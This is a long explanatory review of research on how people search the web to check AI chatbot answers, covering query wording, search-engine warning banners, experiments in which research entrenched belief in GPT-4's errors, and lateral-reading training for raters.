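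The researchers then ran a similar test with an AI chatbot and 793 people. Each participant wrote a question about age and mental ability, and ChatGPT answered it in up to about 250 words. The researchers gave ChatGPT hidden instructions to provide the most relevant and accurate answer for half of the participants, and a balanced answer with pros, cons and several points of view for the other half. Beliefs were again more positive after the balanced answers (3.98 against 3.40), and participants found both kinds of answer equally useful.

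An AI's reply can be narrow even when it includes the opposing view. In a separate study, 774 people read ChatGPT's response to one of two opposite queries, such as "gas prices will go up" or "gas prices will go down". Although the replies included both views, people's beliefs still moved towards the claim in the query.

For an overseer, the main limitation of these studies is that they measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Showing a balanced set of pages is reasonable for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks. It is less obviously right for a false claim, because a search engine that always showed both sides could supply a supporting page where there would otherwise have been none.

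### Can people learn to write better queries?

Elsweiler and colleagues investigated this in three ways. First, they took from the logs of study 5 the 765 queries by people who had checked a misleading article and reached a clear verdict. Of these, 354 came from people who ended up believing the article.

People who believed the false article started with more of the headline's words and kept using them in later queries. Those who correctly rejected it started with less overlap and moved further from the headline as they searched. They also searched slightly more, averaging 1.82 queries against 1.53. Later queries tended to return better sites, and their results had a higher average NewsGuard score (87.3 against 82.9).

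The researchers conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search. That goes a bit beyond this evidence, because nobody assigned these people to search well or badly. Someone who already doubts an article has a reason to avoid its language and to keep looking, so the doubt could have led to both the better queries and the correct verdict.

In the second part of the work, a small language model, Llama 3, replaced the human searchers. It wrote queries to check the 17 false or misleading articles from study 5, and the researchers ran them on Bing. They gave the model either the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. The model then revised its query up to four times using the titles and short extracts in the results, and sometimes also the opening paragraphs of the top two pages. The researchers discarded any page published after the article, to recreate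 what a searcher could have found at the time.

The average scores for the first query were 94.6 with the headline, 95.3 with the headline and first paragraph, and 94.1 with the full text. Only the difference between the last two, about one point, was statistically significant. By the fifth query the differences had nearly vanished. Unlike the people in the logs, the model didn't copy headlines, which may explain why it didn't do badly with the headline alone. It tended to borrow more of an article's wording when it had read the whole article, and the best-performing methods produced queries with the least borrowed wording.

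All of these scores are far above those in the original logs, and the researchers suspect that the web had changed. Nine of the 17 articles had gone offline in the at least two years since publication, and Bing may have ranked other poor pages lower. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about searches for a new falsehood while copies of it are still online. In the simulation, sites lower on the first page of results tended to score slightly better than those at the top, which is a reason to look at the whole page.

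Finally, the researchers turned the lessons into tips and tested them in their experiment with 200 people. Each tip appeared next to the search results and described what successful searchers in earlier work had done. One group saw no tip.

| Tip | Average NewsGuard score of results | Correctly identified the article as false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 60.0% |
| Read the first paragraph fully before searching | 90.3 | 57.1% |
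| Use your own words | 90.8 | 55.1% |
| Make several searches | 91.3 | 51.3% |
| Read all the results before writing a query | 91.9 | 77.8% |

The tips had no significant effect on the quality of the results, the outcome the researchers had registered in advance. They neither planned nor ran a test of the 77.8% in the last row, and with around 40 people per group, the best of four tips could reach that figure by luck. It looks promising enough to test properly.

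Many people seem to have ignored the advice, so we can't conclude that the tactics themselves don't work. People who saw the tip about making several searches made 1.42 on average, compared with 1.27 for those who saw no tip. The researchers suggest that people were confident in their own skills and thought the tips weren't meant for them. An organisation that pays its overseers could go further than an on-screen tip by requiring a second query or writing the first one for them.

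### Do search engines warn people?

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of warning banner that Google has at times put above its results. A low-quality banner says some results may not be reliable, a low-relevance banner says there aren't any great matches, and a third appears when results are changing quickly.

To see how often Google showed these banners, the researchers collected 1.4 million search queries that people had shared as links on social media. They ran all of them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner, and roughly 98% or more of those banners were about relevance. In October 2023, only 301 queries (0.021%) produced a low-quality banner.

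The researchers then trained a model to predict low-quality banners from the query and its results. Counting only cases in which the model was at least 90% confident, they found 58 times as many low-quality data voids as banners in the first round and 29 times as many in the second. The exact multiple depends on the threshold chosen. But a simpler method, which counted results pages whose sites had an average quality score of at most 0.5 out of 1, gave a similar total, 0.6% to 0.8% of queries.

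These voids are rare compared with the 38% of people who saw an unreliable site in study 5. But the two figures come from different samples and measure different things. One unreliable link among ten was enough for a person to count in study 5, but it would barely change the average for a page. Neither figure measures how often an overseer checking AI answers would run into a void.

Google's low-quality banners were also unreliable. When the researchers repeated the same searches every few hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next round. No query that used an advanced search command produced a banner, so a link could limit a search to a single site without triggering one. Some shared links opened searches about vaccines or the "deep state" that could return pages only from sites with quality scores close to zero.

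In August 2024 the low-quality banners stopped appearing in Robertson and colleagues' searches. The average quality score of the results was 0.782 in the first round and 0.792 in the last, so better results don't seem to explain the change. Many queries that used to trigger a warning still led to the same kind of site. The researchers think Google probably dropped the banner or made it extremely rare. It is unclear whether Google has brought it back since their report in February 2025. An overseer who sees no warning therefore can't assume the results are sound.

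The low-relevance banner was still in use in September 2024. It may be the more useful of the two for checking an AI, because a search for the name of a study or person that a chatbot invented should return no good matches.

### Searching with an AI's words

None of these experiments measured how often people paste an AI's words into a search box, or what they find when they do. But there is good reason to expect similar trouble. In Leung and Urminsky's studies, searchers' beliefs influenced their queries only modestly, whereas an AI's answer supplies the actual words. An overseer who doesn't know the subject has few others to choose from.

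Some search terms presuppose an answer. In the ambulance example, an overseer who searches for "how much does an ambulance cost in Japan" has accepted the chatbot's false premise that there is a fee, while a search for "who pays for ambulances in Japan" leaves open whether patients are charged.

The wording of a search affects how strongly a supporting page counts as evidence. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an open query finds support for 85% of true claims and 20% of false ones, while pasting in the claim finds support for 95% and 60%. Pasting turns up supporting pages more often, but the likelihood ratio of such a page is only about 1.6, compared with 4.25 for the open query. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a supporting page raises the probability that the answer is right to 93% with the open query and 83% with the pasted claim. The real numbers will vary by subject, but a gap in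 this direction is expected because true claims often have support under several wordings, while support for a false claim may appear only when the search uses the claim's own wording.

AI errors also differ from fake news in a way that could make some of them easier to check. Other sites repeat a popular false story, but there may be no web pages that support a mistake a chatbot has just made up, so searching should work relatively well on it. Searching should work worst when the AI has repeated a common misconception, because other web pages already repeat it.

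When a false claim contains an invented name, the results depend on how much of the claim the overseer searches for. Suppose a chatbot says the "Brandt-Okafor method" halves recovery time after knee surgery, but no such method exists. Searching for the whole sentence will return pages about knee surgery and faster recovery, because most of the words match something real. Some of those pages will describe real methods that speed up recovery, and a hurried reader may decide the claim is roughly right. Searching for the name alone gives the engine much less to match. If it finds nothing, that strongly suggests the method is made up, although a real but obscure method might be missing too. If it finds one page, the overseer needs to know where the name on that page came from, because another chatbot could have written it. One blog post was enough to produce a result for the invented phrase "nigritude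 ultramarine".

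## What happens when people search to check an AI's answer?

The effect of searching seems to depend on the question. Recchia and colleagues had people research GPT-4's answers to hard specialist questions, and people became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. But *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that search results made people rate an AI's false answers to everyday questions as less accurate. The most likely reason for the difference is how easily people could find the correct answer online.

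### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions with two possible answers each, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The law and surgery questions came from published study materials. The researchers reworded them and added irrelevant details so that Google wouldn't return the originals, and experts confirmed that each still had one clearly correct answer.

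For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and set the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and set the slider a third time. They recorded their screens during the research and were not allowed to use chatbots. The three readings let researchers separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the research.

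GPT-4 answered nine questions correctly in each subject, or 75% overall. Participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". About half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

Participants had good reason to try hard. They earned $17.50 per question, and the 39 people in the second of two waves also earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

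### More confident in right and wrong answers

Research helped on average. Among people who didn't see the guiding questions, it multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by about 2.2, on top of the effect of reading GPT-4's answer. Someone who thought the correct answer was 70% likely before researching would typically end up at about 84%.

Even when GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after researching it, which entrenched the error for anyone who had already accepted it. Between the first and last slider readings, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about half as large when it was wrong as when it was right. The paper shows the rise after research only in a graph, so it's hard to say how large it was.

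All this research, which at 20 minutes per question came to up to 16 hours per person, didn't make people more accurate than the AI. They scored 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them, while always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

These scores don't mean that everyone deferred to GPT-4. A score of 74% implies that people caught 11% of its wrong answers if they accepted 95% of its right ones, or 41% if they accepted only 85%. In the second case, people would be much better at spotting errors, but they would reject enough additional right answers to end up with the same score.

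The guiding questions didn't help overall. In the first wave, people who saw them did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% versus 74%), and in the second there was no clear difference. Experts who reviewed the guidance for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert.

### Was it bias?

Recchia and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A perfect reasoner's confidence should fall on average across all the wrong answers, but it could rise on some of them because even a perfect reasoner will sometimes find misleading support. A rise on only some wrong answers therefore wouldn't show this bias.

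In the earlier example of the supporting page, the overseer's average confidence in the wrong answers falls from 75% to about 66%, because the large drop for answers without a supporting page outweighs the small rise for answers with one.

In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers went up, probably because people gave supporting evidence too much weight or didn't look hard enough for opposing evidence. But the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, so those particular questions may have led to unusually misleading pages.

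Something similar happened in the paper's first study, where 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, and weren't allowed to use the internet. The odds they gave to the AI's initial answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. These factors include the effect of learning the AI's answer, so they aren't comparable with the effect of research alone.

Half of the people in that study also read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. They moved less towards the AI's initial answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people don't consider the alternative enough when they see only one answer. However, the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, and the improvement when the AI was wrong came from an unplanned analysis.

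### People who never saw the AI's answer

Another ten people answered the same 48 questions by searching the web, with no AI answer to start from. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others got only 24 and 28.

The standard deviation of scores, a measure of their spread, was 12 percentage points in this group. Luck alone would produce a spread of about six points if everyone were equally skilled and the questions were equally hard, so some people were probably much better researchers than others. In the main study, the spread was four points without the guiding questions and six with them. Scores would bunch together like this if most people followed GPT-4 most of the time, because they would then get the same questions right and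 wrong.

Seeing the AI's answer may therefore help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. This is only a guess, since the group was tiny, people weren't assigned to it at random, and nobody tried both ways of working.

A searcher who is no more accurate than the AI can still be useful if the searcher works independently. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, a searcher who hasn't seen its answers is right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they will be right 89% of the time, and when they disagree, the overseer knows to look again. The real benefit would be smaller, because some questions are hard for everyone and so mistakes overlap. A searcher who has read the AI's answer and been swayed by it provides less of this benefit, even if they are just as accurate.

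It isn't clear how to pass on the best searchers' methods. Recchia and colleagues trained a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 research sessions from the top two performers, but the trained model did no better than GPT-4o did when simply asked the questions.

### When every fact checks out and the answer is wrong

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in GPT-4's final answer whenever they found support for any claim it made along the way. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible.

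Here is a constructed example from English contract law. A seller posts an offer on Monday, then changes her mind and posts a letter withdrawing it on Tuesday. The buyer receives the offer on Wednesday and posts his acceptance on Thursday. The withdrawal reaches him on Friday. An AI concludes that there is no contract, and gives three reasons:

- A seller can withdraw an offer at any time before the buyer accepts it.
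- A seller can withdraw an offer by letter.
- The seller posted her withdrawal two days before the buyer posted his acceptance.

An overseer who looks up the first two reasons will find them correct, and the third follows from the dates in the question. But the conclusion is wrong. A withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the buyer, whereas an acceptance by post normally takes effect when the buyer posts it, so the parties had a contract on Thursday. The AI left out the rule that decides the case. A page about withdrawing offers might well mention that rule, but an overseer who opened the page to confirm one sentence may stop reading before reaching it.

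True supporting facts are weak evidence for an answer because a wrong answer can easily contain them too. Suppose that each of three supporting facts would check out 95% of the time if the conclusion were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, independently of the others. Confirming all three should raise an overseer's confidence from 75% to only about 78%. An overseer who assumes each fact is twice as likely to check out when the conclusion is right as when it is wrong would reach 96%.

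Other questions leave less room for this mistake. One in the experiment asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in whether they used the word *klaku* or *krixa*, so anyone who looked up both words could more or less settle the matter, while someone who checked only the word in the AI's answer would have learned less. The paper prints one session, apparently from one of the two best searchers, in which the person put both words into a single query.

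The study's instructions may have encouraged people to check parts of an answer in isolation. In the first wave, anyone who ran out of ideas early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes on specific claims in GPT-4's answer that they hadn't yet investigated. The second wave had no such rule, and confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the rule can't fully explain the result.

People make a related mistake when they review the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing and shopping. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster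 but had little effect on accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. These studies were small and didn't test web searching, but they suggest that a process that looks sensible can reassure people without showing that the answer is correct.

### How much weight the result can bear

The biggest gap in Recchia and colleagues' design is that their main study had no comparison group that thought about the AI's answer for another 20 minutes without searching. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore have come from spending more time with the answer, and not from anything people found online. Aslett and colleagues' before-and-after studies have the same weakness, but the team also ran randomised comparisons.

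The participants were also an imperfect stand-in for professional overseers. Few had experience in law or medicine, and at least one passed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed. But many real raters also lack expertise in what they rate, and most have far less than 20 minutes per answer.

The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models would probably get more of these questions right, but their remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to catch. Those mistakes would be harder to study, because a model that was right 95% of the time would make only two or three in 48 questions. A repeat of the experiment would need many more questions to measure what happens when the AI is wrong.

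### An experiment in which search results helped

Nahar and colleagues tested much easier material, using 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Examples include whether spicy food causes ulcers and what happens if you swallow gum. Three language models wrote the answers. Each question had a correct answer, a version with a small but important error, and a version with large errors.

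The 560 participants, all living in the United States, each judged nine answers, three of each kind. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and how confident they were in that rating. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw no search results, another saw screenshots of the top three Google results, and people in the third searched Google themselves.

For the third group, the researchers filled in the search box with a query in advance. People could edit these queries but left 97% of them unchanged. The researchers had collected the fixed screenshots by searching for each question, and 64% of the results people found matched those screenshots, so the query was probably the question itself and not the AI's answer.

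The table shows the average accuracy ratings.

| | Correct answers | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result made people more sceptical of false answers. Searching for themselves also made people more likely to believe correct answers. They rated correct answers 0.74 points higher than answers with small errors, compared with a difference of 0.32 points among people who saw no results.

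Searching still left many errors undetected. People who searched rated answers with small errors 3.42 on average, above the middle of the scale. This matters for oversight because mostly correct answers with one important mistake may be more common than obviously wrong ones, and more likely to get past a reviewer.

Nahar and colleagues think the outcome depended on the information in the search results. About 91% of searches returned at least one page with the correct answer, and only about 9% of individual results contained a wrong one. Around half also contained an AI-generated response, so some participants were partly checking one AI against another. These figures exclude the third of screenshots that the researchers couldn't use.

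### Does searching make people overconfident?

People who ran their own searches were the most confident in their ratings. Their confidence averaged 3.98 out of 5 across the three kinds of answer, compared with 3.78 for those given search results and 3.73 for those given none. Their confidence increased most clearly for correct answers, which they also judged more accurately, so much of the extra confidence may have been justified.

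When answers contained large errors, people who searched for themselves were no better at recognising the errors than people who saw supplied results, but they were significantly more confident in their ratings (3.90 against 3.68). The search results were equally good in both groups, so running the search seems to have added confidence without improving accuracy. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who searched felt more in control. If so, an overseer's added confidence after a search would come partly from having done the searching.

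The average confidence ratings don't show whether people who accepted false answers became surer of them, which would be entrenchment. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgement, so someone who was certain that a false answer was false would also have scored highly. If anything, search results made people trust the AI less overall. People who saw them rated it about 3.3 out of 5 on qualities such as competence and reliability, compared with 3.55 among those who didn't.

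### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Recchia and colleagues | Nahar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Law, surgery and Lojban | Common misconceptions |
| Finding the answer online | Hard, partly by design | Correct answer in about 91% of searches |
| Origin of the false answers | GPT-4's own mistakes | Models told to write false answers |
| Share of answers that were false | 25% | 67% |
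| Search query | Participants' own | Pre-typed, probably the question |
| Comparison | Same people before and after | Separate groups |

The most important difference is probably in what people could find. Many web pages explain that swallowing gum is harmless, and understanding them takes no special knowledge. To answer a question about evidence law, someone may have to find the right rule, notice an exception and apply both to an unfamiliar set of facts. Even if every search returns accurate pages, a non-expert can still be unable to tell which answer is right.

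The origin of the errors also matters. Nahar and colleagues asked the models to add errors to answers they had already got right, so the truth was usually easy to find. GPT-4's own mistakes were on questions that were too hard for it, and such questions are often hard for people too. An overseer's real task is closer to catching this second kind of error, although chatbots sometimes make simple mistakes.

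Query wording may also have contributed, if people searched for the AI's claims rather than the question. Recchia and colleagues' participants could search for the question, but they had just read several paragraphs of the AI's reasoning. They also knew the AI was usually right, which gave them a reason to doubt their own findings when these conflicted with its answer.

Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the experiments can't show how much each one contributes. The amount of effort doesn't explain the difference, since Nahar and colleagues' participants typically took 13 minutes over the whole task, less than Recchia and colleagues' participants were meant to spend researching a single question.

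### How difficulty limits what a search can do

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested 420 people on questions of widely varying difficulty. The raters had experience evaluating AI but no particular expertise in the subjects. They could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

Individual raters were right 79.8% of the time on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions and which its creators called "Google-proof", they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. They could have scored far higher by noticing that the correct option was always listed first, but evidently few did. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 98.3% on SimpleQA Verified and 68.2% on GPQA Diamond.

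Across eight question sets (excluding SimpleQA), the raters' majority answer was right on about 60% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got right, but on only about 29% of those it got wrong. These figures follow from the paper's overall scores and cover mixed tasks, including reading comprehension and spotting deception. This suggests that overseers tend to be weakest where the AI most needs correcting, even before its answer has influenced them.

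Xu and colleagues then showed a smaller group the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, to questions where it was least confident. The group's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's score of 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

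This result is milder than Recchia and colleagues'. When the model was wrong, seeing its suggestions didn't make people less accurate on average. But the suggestions helped least where people most needed help, and people tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

### When people choose whether to check

In ordinary use, people choose whether to research an AI's answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. People could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

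Access to the web didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, depending more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot's style was warm than when it was neutral.

People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check, because people chose their own sources and those who chose AI tools may have differed in other ways. The questions may also have been hard to check with a search engine. One question was which investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India, and the right answer was that none had. A searcher would have had to recognise that the question was misleading, while the chatbot had wrongly given a plausible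 answer, BlackRock.

Showing people how unsure an AI is can also lead them to check its answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared several ways of displaying the AI's uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people and hard medical questions. When people saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning, they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, although the scores came from the same model as the answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

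Showing people material from the original source seems safer than showing them an AI's assessment of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a reference document. Those who saw relevant passages from the document did about as well as those with the full text, and worked faster. People who instead saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Jain and colleagues found a similar difference between showing raters evidence and showing them an AI's verdict.

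People who search can still catch some of a modern model's mistakes. In FACTS Search, one of Xu and colleagues' sets, raters correctly answered 12 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. All 12 were simple questions that someone could look up directly, such as which film produced by Catherine Deneuve is the oldest.

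## Does lateral reading solve the problem?

Lateral reading solves only part of the problem. It means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out who is behind it, which can stop people from trusting unreliable sites that seem to support a claim. Lessons in lateral reading usually improve people's judgement of websites, though often modestly. It helps much less when an AI draws a wrong conclusion from reliable sources, and a chatbot's answer has no author to look up.

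### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Participants could go anywhere on the web and described their thinking as they worked.

In one task, historians, students and fact-checkers compared two web pages about school bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members, and the other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's page had an official-looking logo, an abstract and a list of references. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and several said they made the page more trustworthy. Every fact-checker chose the Academy's page,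 but 60% of the students chose the College's, and historians often thought both sites were reliable.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One of them spent eight seconds there before looking the College up on Wikipedia. When he came back to the article, he noticed the claim that schools should single out no group, and recognised that it probably referred to gay pupils, among others. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

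Another task used minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of a non-profit research body, the Employment Policies Institute. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both. One fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds, found the institute's name on the "About" page and opened its site in a new tab. The description there was bland, so she searched for the institute by name. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, which called the institute a front group. She then followed its citation to a radio story about a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had its own office. This took just over two minutes, and she had barely read the original article.

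In the last task, participants had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine pupils who had sued California over teachers' job protections. Students found the name fastest, but often on a campaign site that they didn't check. Fact-checkers were slower because they read through the search results before opening any, a practice called click restraint. One spent nearly 20 seconds on the results page, then skipped the first three results, all connected to the funder's own organisation, and opened Wikipedia and three news reports.

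| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: verdict on the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Minimum wage: identified the firm behind the site | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Minimum wage: average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit: average time to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Lawsuit: quality of answer and sources (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

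The study compared small groups from different professions, so it can't show how much of the gap came from lateral reading. The fact-checkers also knew more about news outlets and search engines. One historian tried to investigate minimumwage.com from outside the site, but she typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Two of the three tasks also involved organisations that looked more neutral than they were, and finding out who runs a site should help most in such cases.

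### Why checklists fail

Many libraries teach people to judge a web page with a checklist, such as the popular CRAAP test, which covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. In a 2018 article in the education magazine Kappan, Wineburg, McGrew and three colleagues applied the test to minimumwage.com. The site did very well because it was up to date and on topic, gave a street address, linked to university research and had no spelling mistakes.

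The site's owner controls nearly everything on such a list. If unreliable sites can easily copy a feature, it will be almost as common on them as on reliable ones, so its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. A chatbot's answer would also pass most of these tests, since it is usually tidy, relevant and free of spelling mistakes whether or not it is true.

Checking the page itself can also make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports an experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to look for warning signs in the content, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news. Those who learned to consult outside sources trusted true news more and false news less.

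### A version people can learn

The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield turned the fact-checkers' habits into a few short "moves". In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), students were taught four moves: look for trusted work on the subject, find the original, investigate the source, and start again if stuck. Caulfield's better-known version is SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

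Suppose a chatbot tells a rater that "paediatricians advise schools not to single out particular groups in anti-bullying programmes", and links to the College's article. The rater could apply SIFT as follows:

1. **Stop.** The rater works out what the sentence claims, which is that paediatricians in general give this advice.
2. **Investigate the source.** A search for the College's name leads to Wikipedia, which describes a socially conservative association founded in protest at the Academy's position on adoption.
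3. **Find better coverage.** The Academy's own page describes a symposium on bullying that covered risks linked to weight, sexual orientation, race and income. This doesn't show what every paediatrician thinks, but it suggests that the main professional body does pay attention to particular groups.
4. **Trace the claim.** The College's article does give the advice, so the chatbot has reported it correctly.

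The linked page gives the advice, but the chatbot was wrong to attribute it to "paediatricians", because it is the position of a small breakaway group, not of the profession. A rater who only checked whether the page gave the advice would probably have accepted the sentence.

### What teaching achieves

Students readily learn to leave a page, but many still misjudge it. In *Lateral reading* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course. Beforehand, 3 of the 87 students left an unfamiliar climate website to see what others said about it. Afterwards, 67 did, but only 36 of them correctly questioned its credibility. The other 31 trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

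The study had no comparison group, although a jump from 3 to 67 is too large to be explained by taking a similar test twice. A bigger problem is that the climate site was untrustworthy in both versions of the test, so a student who had simply become suspicious of everything could also have rejected it.

*Measuring what matters* found a similar gap between checking and judging well. Among 109 responses from ninth-graders, the share showing an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% to 61% after five lessons. But some students found the most important fact about a site denying human-caused climate change, that large companies such as ExxonMobil funded it, and wrongly concluded that the funding made the site credible.

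The study by Brodsky and colleagues, including Caulfield, did have a comparison group. Four instructors taught the moves to 136 first-year students in some of their civics classes and gave 94 students in other classes the usual course. The test gave each student four problems and included both accurate and untrustworthy material. After the course, the students who had learned the moves both read laterally and reached the right verdict on an average of 1.07 problems, compared with 0.03 for the others. Even so, 39% of the students taught the moves didn't do both on any problem.

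The scoring exaggerates the difference in judgement. A correct verdict earned full marks only if the student's written explanation showed that they had looked beyond the page, so students who reached the correct verdict another way didn't count as successes. The result is better evidence that the lessons changed students' methods than that they improved their verdicts.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on people's own reports of whether they check. Before the lessons, students reported checking between "sometimes" and "often" on average, but only 7% both read laterally and reached the right verdict on at least one problem.

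*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a 2022 field study by Wineburg and colleagues, randomly assigned groups of high-school students rather than individuals. According to Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022), half of the 499 students had six 50-minute lessons and the rest had their normal government classes. Scores rose by 71% in the first group and 25% in the second. These gains are relative to each group's starting score, so they don't show how well the students could judge sources by the end.

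### Tips, payment and newer evidence

Brief tips help much less than lessons. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed people in the UK a single Facebook-style post about science and let them research it online. Some first saw a pop-up explaining lateral reading and click restraint, and some were promised double pay for a correct verdict. In the second experiment, 3,003 people judged posts from little-known sources, and half of the posts were scientifically valid.

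| | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% |
| Pop-up tips | 66.2% |
| Double pay if correct | 71.2% |
| Both | 72.9% |

The tips in Panizza and colleagues' pop-up had no significant effect on whether people got the verdict right, though they slightly improved a finer-grained accuracy score. In the first experiment, which included familiar sources, they made no difference to accuracy overall. People typically spent only 11 seconds on the pop-up, so the weak result is little evidence of what proper training would do. Elsweiler and colleagues' on-screen search tips also had disappointing results.

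Paying professional raters for accuracy could help, but an employer can only do it on items whose correct answer it already knows. It may also not be enough for hard questions, since Recchia and colleagues' bonuses didn't stop people from becoming more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

The broadest summary is *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), a meta-analysis of 64 studies of teaching people to assess sources. In the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average benefit was 0.55 standard deviations, which would put a typical taught person ahead of about 71% of untaught people. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Lateral reading had a larger average benefit than the other methods, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level chosen for the meta-analysis,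 not at the usual 5%.

In the meta-analysis, lessons improved people's search behaviour more than their judgement of credibility (average effects of 0.51 and 0.29 across all teaching methods). This fits the classroom results, in which many students learned to look elsewhere but still reached the wrong verdict. The meta-analysis left out studies that dealt only with checking claims, so its averages don't directly show how well people would check a chatbot's statements.

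*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial published in July 2026, randomly assigned 2,666 German adults to learn lateral reading, to learn a strategy for searching for evidence about a claim, or to a control group. Both strategies improved discernment slightly, though some of the improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group. They hadn't necessarily forgotten what they learned, because discernment had improved in every group, including the control group.

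There is little other evidence on how long the benefits last. Brodsky and colleagues tested students two weeks after their last practice sessions and not again. Edutopia mentions a three-month period before the final test in the high-school study, but this may include the lessons. An organisation that trains its raters once shouldn't assume the effect will persist. Raters who use the method every day might retain it better than people who learned it for a study, though none of these trials tested that.

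### Why searching alone had worse results

These findings are compatible with the results of Aslett and colleagues, who told people to search but didn't train them to choose sources. Lateral reading adds the step of checking a page's source before counting the page as evidence.

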